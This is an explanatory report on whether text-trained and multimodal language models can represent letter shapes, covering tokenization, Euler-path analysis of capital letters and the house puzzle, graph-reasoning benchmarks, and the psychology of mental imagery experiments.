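# Can text-trained models simulate spatial procedures, and do they know when they cannot?

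## What is a spatial procedure, and what can a model learn about one from text?

A spatial procedure is a sequence of steps whose correctness depends on the positions, shapes or connections of things. Examples include tying a knot, writing a letter by hand and drawing a figure without lifting the pen. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in large part on text, and some only on text. They answer questions about spatial procedures in ordinary sentences, and the style of an answer reveals little about whether the model used anything like a shape to produce it.

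A good answer to "List the strokes of a capital R, in order" has three parts: a vertical line from top to bottom, a curve from the top of that line out to the right and back to its middle, and a slanting line from there down to the right. A model might produce the same words from some internal layout of the letter, because handwriting worksheets contain nearly the same sentence, or by stringing together stroke-like phrases that happen to be right. Marking the answer is also harder than it looks, because some teachers join the curve and the slanting line and teach R in two strokes.

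### Tokens and next-token training

A language model receives a typed R as part of a sequence of numbers, not as a drawing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that it first converts training text into tokens, "short chunks of text often just a few characters long". Each token has a number in a fixed list. According to NVIDIA, the list for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, has 129,280 entries. A capital R standing alone has its own entry, but the R at the start of a common word such as "Ready" usually does not, because the whole word has a single number. The same sentence yields the same numbers in Garamond and in Helvetica, because tokens do not record typeface.

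Training then consists of prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the list as the possible next one, and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to lower a penalty. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the penalty is the sum, over every position t, of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability and large when it did not. Nothing in the formula refers to shape. But suppose the text runs "go back to the top, curve round to the middle, then add a slanting", and the next word is "leg". A model that somehow encodes the layout of an R will predict that word well. So will a model that has merely met the phrase many times. The penalty is equally low for both, which is why good prediction alone cannot settle what a model has learned.

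To get from the incoming tokens to a prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. If a model has a layout of the letter while it answers, the layout must be in those activations or in text the model has already written. Current models often write a lot of text before they answer. This text is made up of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists as supported, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own models' reasoning as "the step-by-step thinking it writes out before it acts". A model can use this text as scrap paper, noting that the stem runs from one point to another and working out the next point from there. It can also write sentences that have little to do with how it arrives at the answer.

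### Where text carries shape

People have written down a great many shapes. Handwriting manuals give instructions for letters, type designers describe the features of their typefaces, and dictionaries of Chinese print stroke-order tables. Programmers write vector graphics, which are drawings in the form of code. Others build pictures out of rows of keyboard characters, and geometry problems and maps supply coordinates. An instruction for R in a children's workbook might read:

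> Start at the top. Pull straight down. Jump back to the top, go round to the middle, and slide down to the right.

The same letter in SVG, the usual vector format on the web, could look like this:

```
M10 10 V90
M10 10 H40 A20 20 0 0 1 40 50 H10
M30 50 L60 90
```

Here M moves the pen to a point without drawing, and the two numbers after it give the point's distance from the left and top edges. V and H draw vertical and horizontal lines, A draws an arc, and L draws a straight line to the point that follows. The three rows make the stem, the bowl and the leg.

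The workbook gives the order of the strokes but leaves their positions vague. The code specifies the positions and shows that the leg starts 20 units to the right of the stem, a detail missing from the workbook. In other typefaces the leg starts at the stem, and this difference determines whether the letter has an Euler path (a route that covers every line exactly once without lifting the pen). The order of the rows in the code need not match any order taught in schools. Font files are even further from handwriting, since most of them store a letter's outline instead of its strokes. For an R, they store one boundary around the outside and another around the hole.

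Character art poses its own difficulty because a vertical line becomes a column of symbols, and a whole row of other symbols separates each one from the next in the token sequence. A model therefore has to count columns to recover the line.

It is hard to establish how much of this material any given model was trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists general web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code among the training text. Those categories are broad enough to include every kind of writing just described, but they don't show how much of each kind was used.

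Spelling shows that information about form can reach a model indirectly. Models can often spell, even though a model that receives "Ready" as one number isn't given its letters. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small predictor (a probe) to decide whether a token contained a particular letter, based on the numbers a model uses to represent that token. They balanced the examples, including for length, so that guessing would score 50%. The probe was right 84.0% of the time on GPT-J, an open text-trained model from 2021, and 66.7% of the time on nanoGPT, a much smaller model that they trained themselves on about 13 billion tokens of web text.

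To find the source of this knowledge, Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT again on damaged text. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with the same random string every time, which keeps grammar and meaning but breaks the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. Accuracy fell to 53.8%. In another, they replaced every letter at random, which ought to leave nothing to learn, but accuracy still reached 58.2%. The extra accuracy came from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its rules for merging letters influence which tokens tend to follow which, and the model learns that pattern. When they used whole words as tokens instead, accuracy fell to exactly 50.0% with both kinds of damage.

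So a model can learn facts about form that nobody gives it directly, in ways few people would expect. But detecting a letter at above-chance rates is far from spelling reliably, and it doesn't require any information about the letter's shape. A model may encode that a word contains an "e" without representing the closed loop and open tail of the letter.

One group of researchers supplied the shape itself. A Chinese language model normally receives each character as an index number, just as an English one receives tokens. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026)

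 replaced that number with a small picture of the glyph, the drawn form of the character in a particular typeface. The pictures ranged from 80 by 80 pixels down to 8 by 8, and some showed only the top half of the character. The models in *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* then learned to predict the next character as usual. Prediction held up under the cropping, and the pictures sped up the early part of learning. Glyphs evidently contain information that helps with ordinary prediction, and a model that works from index numbers has to recover it from usage or do without. Faster learning of Chinese is a different achievement from describing a character's strokes, though, and the experiment bears only on the former.

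### What the model learned from, and what the prompt contains

From here on, a text-trained model is one that learned only from text and code. A multimodal model also learned from images, and it is still multimodal when a question includes no picture. Discussions of whether "language models" understand shape often don't distinguish between the two.

| Model and prompt | Possible sources for the shape of an R |
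|---|---|
| Text-trained model, text prompt | Written traces of shape, and anything the prompt describes |
| Multimodal model, text prompt | The same, plus whatever training on images left behind |
| Multimodal model, image prompt | All of these, plus the particular glyph in the picture |

A multimodal model that correctly lists the strokes of R from a typed question may have learned them from images, so its success does not show that text was enough. If the model fails when given a picture, the cause may be poor vision, so the failure is little evidence about what can be learned from text.

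The leading models of late 2026 are multimodal. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion text tokens and more than a billion images, including diagrams, along with audio and video. It applies the same description to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which presumably includes GPT-6.2 Astra. The model accepts text and images and returns text.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same ranges for text and images, with no audio or video. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says the newer model reads detailed images but doesn't describe its training data, though the company's general notice on training lists images among the material for its Claude models. Google advertises "multimodal understanding" for Gemini 4 Neon, also without describing the training data. In the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's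 Center for Research on Foundation Models, Google lists images, audio and video in pre-training but doesn't name Gemini 4.

Someone who types the request about R into one of these systems is therefore giving a text prompt to a multimodal model. Text-trained models still exist. NVIDIA lists text as the data modality of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the August 2026 version accepts only text as input. Such models, and older ones such as GPT-J, provide a cleaner test of what a model can learn from text alone.

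A model given a picture may still not perceive the shapes in it. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested fifteen multimodal models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the typography of text in images, using questions where guessing would score 25%. The models read the words well but did poorly on questions about how the words looked. The paper attributes most of this weakness to gaps in the training data, with one exception that it attributes to a limit of the architecture. The models' makers have since replaced them, and visual skills are improving quickly. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Anthropic reports 44.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.4% for Fable 5.2. Models that read charts better may or may not also be better at recognizing letterforms.

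### Three explanations of an answer

A model that gets the strokes of R right may have a usable spatial representation, meaning that its activations or its working text hold the positions and connections of the letter's parts and that its answer depends on them. We specify "usable" because activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes. Consistent answers when the prompt changes the letter would support this explanation. If the prompt turns the letter upside down, the model should move the two loose ends (the foot of the stem and the end of the leg) from the bottom to the top, but still count two and say that the same parts touch. If the prompt removes the leg, the model should count only one loose end.

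Rules and recalled facts would be simpler explanations of the same success. If a model relies on recall, its accuracy should depend on how often people have written about the item, so it should be high for R, lower for a letter in a rare script, and poor for a figure without a name. One such figure is a vertical line with a short bar extending left from its midpoint and another extending right from its foot. There is no familiar sentence about this figure to recall, but a model can still apply a rule by listing the junctions from the description and counting three loose ends. This makes it hard to distinguish rule-following from spatial representation by answers alone, and an accurate list of junctions is arguably a spatial representation itself. Probes and other analyses of activations can provide more evidence than answers can.

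The remaining possibility is confabulation, which is a fluent report of something the speaker did not perceive, know or do, made without intent to deceive. A questioner can look for it by inventing a letter, never describing it, and asking the model for its strokes. It would favor confabulation if the model gave a detailed answer that changed on each run and contradicted its replies to follow-up questions. Developers more often use the term hallucination, which Anthropic explains as "stating false information as if it were true". Confabulation also covers a case that this wording misses. A model may recall the strokes of R correctly and add that it pictured the letter and traced it. Its account of how it produced the strokes may be false even though the strokes are right, so the two need separate tests.

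Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones. If a model puts the leg of an R in the wrong place and its follow-up answers all fit that position, it probably has an inaccurate representation of the letter. If the prompt describes an altered R and the model lists the strokes of the ordinary one, it is probably recalling the letter instead of following the description. If its errors change from run to run with no pattern, it seems more likely to be making up its answers. These are matters of degree, and the same model may work differently on an R than on an unfamiliar figure.

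Whether a model can tell which of these it is doing depends partly on calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its actual rate of success. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence for each of a hundred letters, about eighty of its stroke lists should be correct. Knowing more does not automatically make a model better calibrated. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, a multimodal model, factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up, and graded its answers as right, wrong or declined. It gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, so it declined less often.

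## What must be known to trace a letter or test it for an Euler path?

A person can draw a capital P without lifting the pen or going over any part twice, but cannot draw a capital A that way. Whether this is possible depends on how many lines meet at each point of the letter, so anyone who knows the rule can settle the question by counting. The problem is convenient to give a language model because the answer is certain and a program can check every step that leads to it.

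The rule comes from Leonhard Euler's 1736 solution to a puzzle about the town of Königsberg. Seven bridges connected the two banks of its river and two islands, and people asked whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once and return to its starting point. *Computational Complexity for Physicists* explains that the puzzle reduces to a figure with four points, one for each piece of land, and seven lines for the bridges. Euler counted the lines at each point instead of searching through all possible walks.

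### Euler's condition

The degree of a point is the number of line ends that meet there. A figure is connected if its lines lead from any point to any other. A connected figure has an Euler path exactly when 0 or 2 of its points have odd degree. If no points have odd degree, the path ends where it began, and if 2 do, it starts at one of them and ends at the other.

The condition is necessary because a pen passing through a point arrives along one line and leaves along another, which uses two line ends. A point where an odd number of lines meet must therefore be the start or the finish of the path, so there can be at most two such points. In Königsberg, one piece of land had five bridges and the other three had three each. All four had an odd number, so no walk could cross every bridge exactly once.

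A figure with exactly one odd point is impossible. Every line has two ends, so

sum of all degrees = 2 × number of lines

and an even total cannot contain an odd number of odd terms.

A path also always exists when the condition holds. If the pen starts at one of the two odd points and keeps moving along unused lines, it can get stuck only at the other odd point, because every other point it reaches has an unused line leading away. Any lines still unused then have an even number of ends at each point, so they form closed loops. At least one loop touches the route, because the figure is connected, and the route can take in that loop as a detour. Repeating this eventually uses every line. Euler stated this half of the result without proving it, and the German mathematician Carl Hierholzer's proof was published in 1873.

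When there are more than two odd points, the pen has to lift. If a figure has k odd points, with k at least 2, the fewest strokes needed to draw it is k/2, where a stroke is one continuous movement of the pen. At least k/2 strokes are needed because every odd point has to be the end of some stroke, and a stroke has only two ends. That many is enough because joining the odd points in pairs with k/2 imaginary lines makes all the degrees even, so one closed route covers every line. Erasing the imaginary lines splits that route into k/2 strokes.

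The ban on retracing is essential. If the pen may go over every line twice, each line counts as two, so every degree is even and the pen can draw any connected figure without lifting. A model that answers "yes" for a capital A may not have applied the ban.

### Sans-serif capitals

To apply the rule to a letter, we have to treat its strokes as lines without thickness. *How does a topologist classify the letters of the alphabet?* (López, 2014) does this for sans-serif capitals and also treats them as elastic. C, I and L then count as the same letter, because each can be bent and stretched into the others. Lengths, angles and curves don't affect Euler's condition either, since a bend is a point of degree 2, which is even. The answer depends only on the letter's loose ends and junctions.

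A capital A has two feet of degree 1, an apex of degree 2, and two points of degree 3 where the crossbar meets the sides. Four of these points have odd degree, so the letter takes two strokes, for instance an upside-down V and then the crossbar. E also has four odd points, at the ends of its three arms and where the middle arm meets the stem. One stroke can draw the top arm, the stem and the bottom arm, and a second can draw the middle arm.

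In P, the foot has degree 1 and the point where the bowl returns to the stem has degree 3. No other point has odd degree, so one stroke is enough. The stroke starts at the foot and goes up the stem, around the bowl, and back to the junction.

| Capital, in a plain sans serif | Odd points | Fewest strokes |
|---|---|---|
| D, O | 0 | 1 |
| C, I, L, P | 2 | 1 |
| R, leg starting where bowl meets stem | 2 | 1 |
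| R, leg starting further along the bowl | 4 | 2 |
| A, E, T, X | 4 | 2 |
| H | 6 | 3 |

R appears twice because its answer depends on the typeface. If the leg starts where the bowl meets the stem, four lines meet there, and the only odd points are the two feet. The pen can go up the stem, round the bowl and down the leg. If the leg starts further along the bowl, there are two junctions of degree 3 instead of one of degree 4, and the letter needs two strokes. The R drawn by the SVG code in the previous section has this second form. So does the R in the typeface López uses, where R falls into the same class as A.

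So "Can you draw a capital R without lifting the pen or retracing?" has no single right answer. A careful respondent would ask about the typeface or state an assumption about it. Serifs can also change the answer. A short bar across the foot of a P gives the foot degree 3 and adds two loose ends, which raises the number of odd points from two to four.

The count of odd points is also a rather coarse measure of what a model knows about a letter. A and E both have four odd points, although A encloses a hole and E doesn't. A model that confused the two letters would still give the right number of strokes for both.

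### The house, with and without its roof

A popular children's puzzle asks for a house in one line: a square with both diagonals and a triangular roof. In Germany it comes with a rhyme of eight syllables, one for each line. Number the corners 1 at bottom left, 2 at bottom right, 3 at top right and 4 at top left, and call the tip of the roof 5. The lines are then

```
1-2  2-3  3-4  4-1  1-3  2-4  3-5  4-5
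```

Points 1 and 2 have degree 3, points 3 and 4 have degree 4, and the tip of the roof has degree 2. An Euler path therefore exists, and it must run from one bottom corner to the other. One route is 1-2-3-1-4-3-5-4-2, which uses each of the eight lines once.

The house also illustrates Hierholzer's detour. Suppose a child starts with 1-2-4-1-3-2 and gets stuck at corner 2. The three unused lines are the two sides of the roof and the top of the square, and they form a triangle that touches the route at corner 4. If the child goes round the triangle on reaching corner 4 and then continues as before, the route becomes 1-2-4-3-5-4-1-3-2, which uses every line.

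The list above leaves out the point where the diagonals cross in the middle of the square. Counting it as a sixth point would split each diagonal in two and give ten lines. But the new point has degree 4, so the answer would stay the same.

The puzzle is well known, so a model could produce a correct route from memory alone. Removing the roof is a simple way to check for this. It leaves a square with its diagonals, whose four corners all have degree 3, so no Euler path exists. A model relying on memory will probably still answer that one exists, or give a route through point 5, which was removed with the roof.

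This variant is also common in puzzle books, so less familiar changes make a stricter test. If we keep the roof and remove the diagonal from 1 to 3, the odd points become 2 and 3. A path still exists, such as 2-1-4-2-3-4-5-3, but none can start at corner 1. If we instead add an upside-down roof below the complete house, every point has an even number of lines and the pen can start anywhere.

### Four stages, and how each can fail

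To find an Euler path from a letter's name, a model has to recover the letter's shape, turn it into points and lines, apply the rule for Euler paths, and then produce a route and check it. Only the first step requires knowing what the letter looks like.

A mistake about a letter's shape carries through every later step. If the leg of R starts on the bowl in a given typeface, a model that places it at the stem will count two odd points and offer a route up the stem, round the bowl and down the leg. The reasoning is valid for the shape the model assumed, but the answer is wrong for this typeface.

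Errors in turning the shape into points and lines are harder to catch, because some of them still give the right answer. Suppose a model lists A as two sides and a crossbar, and overlooks that the crossbar cuts each side in two. It then counts one line end at each junction instead of three. One and three are both odd, so it still finds four odd points. Merging two nearby junctions can change the answer. In the R with its leg on the bowl, this replaces two points of degree 3 with one of degree 4, and the answer changes from two strokes to one.

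A model can also count correctly and then use the wrong rule. It might require every degree to be even, which is the condition for returning to the start, and so reject P. It might confuse Euler paths with Hamilton paths, which visit every point once and need not use every line. The house without its roof has a Hamilton path, 1-2-3-4, but no Euler path. A subtler mistake would be to use López's measure, the number of pieces left after deleting a point. Deleting the junction of P leaves two pieces, although three lines meet there, because the bowl still connects two of them. A and P look alike by that measure, so López needs a further argument to tell them apart.

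Finally, a model may be right that a path exists and still give a bad route. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) shows such failures on a related problem, finding a route between two points in a graph described in text. The models were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are text-trained, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o3. Accuracy on complete routes fell abruptly to zero or near zero as the problems required searching further ahead. In some settings, the models used nonexistent lines more than half the time. Limits on output length did not cause these failures. The graphs were far larger than any letter, but the same kind of mistake would spoil a route through the house.

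A program can easily detect such mistakes by checking that the route through the house has eight steps, that each step is on the list of lines, and that no line is used twice. It does not need a reference answer, which matters because the puzzle has dozens of solutions.

To find out where a model goes wrong, a tester can skip the early stages by supplying the list of lines. For the R with its leg on the bowl, the list is

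```
a-b  b-c  c-d  d-b  d-e
```

where a is the foot of the stem, b the point where bowl meets stem, c the top, d the start of the leg and e its end. The prompt need not mention a letter at all. If a model fails on "R" but succeeds on this list, the trouble lies in recovering the shape or in converting it. A description of the glyph in words separates those two, because it supplies the shape and leaves the conversion to the model. If the model fails on the list as well, the trouble lies in the rule or the route.

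Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, did something similar with pictures, asking multimodal models from the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3-VL families for counts, such as the number of different closed Euler paths in a drawing. All the points in those drawings have even degree, so at least one such path always exists and the questions don't test Euler's condition itself. Each model had to write out the structure it saw before answering, and in a control condition it received the correct structure as text.

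A final score alone does not show whether a model misread a drawing or miscounted its structure. The main model in Liu's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 144 errors when it reasoned in words about the smaller drawings. In 115 of them, it had copied the structure perfectly and then miscounted. It also got the other 29 questions wrong when it received the structure as text, so poor reading alone accounted for none of the errors. When the model could write and run a program, reading the picture became the weak point. Given exact text, it answered 57 of 60 questions about large grids correctly, but in a single look at the picture it missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones.

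A typed question about R gives the model no picture to copy, but a tester can still ask it to list the letter's points and lines first. The tester can then compare the list with the actual glyph, though this doesn't show whether the model relies on the list when it answers.

Once the list is in the prompt, very little of the task is spatial. The degree of a point is the number of times its label appears in the list. In the list for R, a and e appear once, b and d three times, and c twice. A model can find the odd points by counting labels, without using their positions on the page.

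### Stroke order is a custom

An Euler path is easy to confuse with the strokes that schools teach, since both describe how a pen moves through a letter. Euler's condition gives the fewest strokes a shape allows, while schools choose strokes for reasons such as legibility and the comfort of the hand. Many schools teach A in three strokes, although two would do. Many also have children start P at the top, although drawing it in a single stroke requires starting at the foot or where the bowl rejoins the stem.

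Chinese characters show the difference. 口 ("mouth") is a closed box with no odd points, so one stroke could cover it, but by convention it takes three. 王 ("king") needs at least four strokes, which is also the conventional number. But writers in mainland China usually make the second horizontal line before the vertical one, while writers in Japan usually do the reverse. Both orders are correct, so nobody could work out either from the shape alone.

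A model that gives the conventional order has therefore learned that convention, whether or not it also represents the letter's shape. The same applies to the request "List the strokes of a capital R, in order", because the letter's shape determines where the strokes lie but not the order in which schools teach them. A correct answer to a question about Euler paths is better evidence of spatial knowledge, if the model has not memorized the answer for that letter.

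### Tests on graphs given as text

Researchers have tested models on Euler paths mainly by describing abstract graphs in text, which covers only the later stages. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested models on eight kinds of graph problem, including Hamilton paths but not Euler paths. This early work is now dated, but one finding is still relevant. When asked whether two points were connected, the models seemed to go partly by how often the prompt mentioned each point. That count is a poor guide to connection, but it is the right one for checking Euler's condition.

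Agrawal, Vasania and Tan (2024), in *Can LLMs perform structured graph reasoning tasks?*, tested Euler paths with true-or-false questions about graphs of 5 to 15 points. They used equal numbers of true and false cases and tested five models, of which only GPT-4 was multimodal. Claude 2 and Llama 2 did slightly better than chance, while the others did no better and tended to answer yes. Each setting had only ten questions, though, and random guessing would get six or more right about 38% of the time.

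*GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest recent results. It tests whether models can tell if an Euler path exists in graphs of 15 to 40 points, each presented in four formats. Five of the eight models are text-trained, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama models. The other three are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are multimodal, and o3-mini, which accepts only text. The table shows the average accuracy of all eight, in percent, on this question and on a simpler one for comparison.

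| How the prompt gives the graph | Euler path, dense graphs | Euler path, sparse graphs | Are two points connected? Sparse graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, one per line | 71.10 | 98.99 | 87.33 |
| Compact list of lines | 75.05 | 98.15 | 87.95 |
| Table of 0s and 1s | 96.75 | 100.00 | 60.52 |
| Neighbors of each point | 93.88 | 96.42 | 89.07 |

The format matters a great deal on dense graphs, which have many lines. This makes sense if the models are counting degrees, because a table puts all of a point's connections in one row and a list of neighbors puts them in one entry, while sentences scatter them across the prompt.

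The average score of 100% on sparse graphs is suspiciously good. It means that even Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 38% on the easier half of the benchmark, made no mistakes. Yet with the same tables, the models often failed to determine whether two points were connected, which is necessary to justify a "yes" to the Euler question. It isn't necessary for a "no", since three odd points are enough to rule out an Euler path.

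The likely explanation is that nearly all the correct answers were "no". Consider a random graph of n points in which each pair has an even chance of being joined. The probability that at most two points are odd is

(1 + n(n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

which is about 0.65% for 15 points and about one in 700 million for 40. Unless Xu and colleagues deliberately added graphs with Euler paths, a model could score close to 100% on the sparse graphs by always saying no. The lower scores on dense graphs show that the models did not always say no there, but a yes-or-no score still can't reveal whether a model applied the rule.

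*GTA* includes an example of a model failing to use information it already has. GPT-4o mini had to decide whether points 14 and 3 were connected in a graph with 17 points and 17 lines. When the graph was described in sentences, the model copied out the lines correctly, including 4-14, 8-4 and 8-3, but then followed a different line from point 3 and concluded that no route existed. It found the route 14-4-8-3 immediately when it was given a list of each point's neighbors instead.

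A model gains little by guessing when it has to give the route itself. *KORGym* (2025), a collection of more than fifty games for language models, asks for the route in a game called One Stroke Drawing, which gives each model 50 different puzzles. *KORGym* classes this game as mathematical and logical reasoning, and mazes and sliding puzzles as spatial reasoning. Some of the models' answers fit that classification, since they name the Euler path as their method before they start computing. In the mathematical and logical category as a whole, o3-mini scored 77% and GPT-4o 12% on a normalized scale, but those scores combine about a dozen games.

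None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, and older models' scores are a poor guide to what those can do. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave multimodal models a visual puzzle also called One Stroke, though it is not about Euler paths. The player draws a single line across a colored grid to separate the colors. GPT-5.5 solved none of the puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.33%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 70.67%.

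A search of the preprint literature found no test of Euler paths on letter shapes. The published results therefore give little evidence about whether models can recover a letter's shape, the only stage that depends on appearance. Given those results, applying the rule is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a recent model, because a letter has far fewer points than the graphs in these benchmarks.

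Anyone building such a test will have to account for the opposite bias to the one in random graphs. In a plain sans serif, 16 of the 26 capitals have an Euler path regardless of design details, 8 have none (A, E, F, H, K, T, X and Y), and G and R depend on the typeface. A model that answered yes every time would be right for at least 16 of the 26 letters, or about 62%.

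## Do such tasks need mental pictures?

People who count the loose ends of a capital R in their heads often report that they pictured the letter and looked at it. A program can get the same number without a picture, by counting labels in a list of lines. In what is known as the imagery debate, psychologists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what goes on in people who report such pictures. The debate bears on language models because a common argument against them is that questions about shape need mental pictures, a text-trained model has none, and so it cannot really answer them.

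### Content and format

The content of a representation is what it represents, and its format is how it represents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* entry gives the example of a picture and a sentence, which can both represent a red apple on a green table. Many parts of the picture represent part of the scene, but very few parts of the sentence do.

A capital L can be stored in either way:

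```
Depictive        Propositional

#  .  .          vertical(a)
#  .  .          horizontal(b)
#  #  #          joined(foot of a, left end of b)
```

The grid has a depictive format, in which parts of the representation stand for parts of the thing. The list has a propositional format, which is built like a sentence from symbols for objects and relations. The distance between the top of the L and its right-hand tip can be measured on the grid, even though nobody entered it. The list doesn't include that distance, and it doesn't specify the lengths of the strokes, which a grid must. Adding coordinates to the list would supply this information, but the format would still be propositional.

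Stephen Kosslyn, the psychologist who did most to develop the depictive account, held that people use both formats. In his account, the mind builds an image from stored information in a "visual buffer", and some of the processes that recognize shapes in ordinary vision then work on that image. Kosslyn compared the buffer to an array in a computer's memory, whose cells don't have to be physically next to each other as long as the program treats them as neighbors. A depictive format therefore doesn't require a literal picture in the head.

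The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the propositional account, accepted that people experience picturing things but denied that this experience reveals the format of the underlying representation. On this view, an image is already an interpretation, closer to a description of a scene than to a snapshot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *Mental Imagery* entry warns that writers often use "imagery" both for the experience and for supposed inner pictures that cause it. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the experience occurs, and the dispute is about the inner pictures.

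### Times that rise with angle and distance

Mental imagery was out of favor for much of the twentieth century, when behaviorist psychologists distrusted reports of private experience. *On Picturing a Candle* recounts that interest in imagery returned partly because researchers found ways to time it.

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape and differed only in orientation, by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, which kept people from relying on a single distinctive feature. The adults pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

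Correct "same" answers took about 1 second when the orientations matched and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they differed by 180 degrees. The times rose almost linearly with the angle, at a rate equivalent to turning the object about 60 degrees per second. Only 3.2% of answers were wrong. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object to match the other.

The result is striking because rotation doesn't have to work this way. To turn a point (x, y) through an angle θ about the origin, a program computes

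x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ
y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ

which takes as long for 20 degrees as for 160. The straight line suggests that people go through intermediate orientations, but it doesn't reveal their format. A program that applied these formulas to a list of coordinates, two degrees at a time, would also take longer for larger angles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another explanation, from Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes during a version of the task. They argued that larger angles took longer because people looked back and forth between the drawings more often to compare features.

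Shepard and Metzler also found evidence against the idea that people rotate a flat picture in their heads. Half of the "same" pairs differed by a rotation in the plane of the page, and the other half by a rotation in depth, which changes the lengths and angles in the drawing. People were no slower on the depth pairs, which suggests that whatever they were rotating represented a solid object rather than the lines on the card.

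In an experiment published in 1978 with Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser, Kosslyn applied the same method to distance. People memorized a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. They pictured the map, focused on one landmark and then heard the name of another. If it was on the map, they imagined a speck moving to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. Across the 21 pairs of landmarks, response times rose almost linearly with distance. When the experimenters told people to decide as fast as possible whether the landmark was on the map, without having to use the image, distance did not affect response times.

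Lee Brooks's 1968 experiment is the closest to the tasks in this report. *Item Concreteness and Spatial Location as Sources of Conflict* (Byrne, 1972), a thesis that Brooks supervised, describes the method. People memorized an outline drawing of a block capital F, then went round its corners in their heads. For each corner, they answered yes if it was at the very top or bottom of the letter and no otherwise. They were fairly quick when they spoke their answers, but much slower when they had to point to Ys and Ns scattered down a sheet. When they instead classified each word of a memorized sentence by its part of speech, pointing was faster than speaking, so pointing was not slower in general. Remembering the F seems to interfere with guiding the hand by eye, much as remembering a sentence interferes with speaking.

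This is better evidence than people's own descriptions of what they did, but it still concerns how people do the task and not what the task requires. A list of coordinates is enough:

```
(0,0) (0,10) (6,10) (6,8) (2,8)
(2,6) (5,6) (5,4) (2,4) (2,0)
```

These pairs are the ten corners of a block F, listed clockwise from the bottom left. The second number in each pair is the corner's height. The answer is yes whenever the height is 0 or 10, so the answers, in order, are three yeses, six noes and a yes.

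### Tacit knowledge

Pylyshyn's main reply was that the experiments measured what people know about seeing. Someone asked to imagine a speck crossing an island knows that a longer journey takes more time, so they wait longer before pressing the button when the distance is greater. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without noticing or being able to state it. If Pylyshyn is right, the response times come from people's beliefs about movement, and a propositional system with the same beliefs could produce the same times.

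Pylyshyn supported the reply by changing the instructions. When people imagined a light going off at one place on a map and coming on at another, distance no longer affected how long they took. A delay caused by a fixed property of the mental medium should be hard to remove just by describing a different event.

Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker tried to answer this in 1982 with an experiment in which they never mentioned images or scanning to participants. They showed people a few dots, removed them and then presented an arrow. People had to decide whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been, and they took longer when the dot was farther away. Pylyshyn later suggested that people in such experiments attach remembered things to locations in the scene they are looking at, so the distances are in real space. Tacit knowledge seems a weaker explanation of Brooks's results, since few people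 would expect pointing to slow them down on letters but not on sentences. Those results leave open whether pointing and the letter task compete for a picture-like medium or just for attention to locations.

### Finding an umbrella in a D and a J

Tacit knowledge is least able to explain discoveries people make in their mental images. If an image is only an interpretation, people should not be able to find anything in it that they didn't put there. Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg reported in 1985 that people could not. They showed people ambiguous figures such as the duck/rabbit, a drawing that looks like either animal, and asked them to find the other animal in a mental image of it. No one succeeded until they had drawn the figure from memory and looked at the drawing.

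In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) gave people simpler figures to assemble from spoken instructions, a task researchers have since adapted for language models. In one experiment, twelve students closed their eyes and mentally combined pairs of familiar shapes, such as an X laid over an H. They reported 120 geometric forms that were in neither original shape, and 39 letters, numbers or pictured objects, including an hourglass.

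In the next experiment, the same students had to recognize the whole figure after several changes. For example, they imagined a D, turned it 90 degrees to the right, put a 4 above it and removed the part of the 4's horizontal line to the right of its vertical line. The result looks like a sailboat. Their drawings showed that they carried out the changes correctly on 43 of 72 trials. On those 43, they named the intended object 25 times and another reasonable one 5 times. On the 14 trials where the drawing was badly wrong, they never named a suitable object. Success therefore depended on assembling the figure, which is hard to explain if people were guessing from the words.

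Finke and colleagues then tested guessing directly by having a new group of twelve guess the final object after every step. One sequence turned a D on its side and added a J below it to make an umbrella. Participants never guessed correctly after the first step, and did so on only 4.2% of trials after the second. When they had made all the changes correctly, they identified the object 47.9% of the time.

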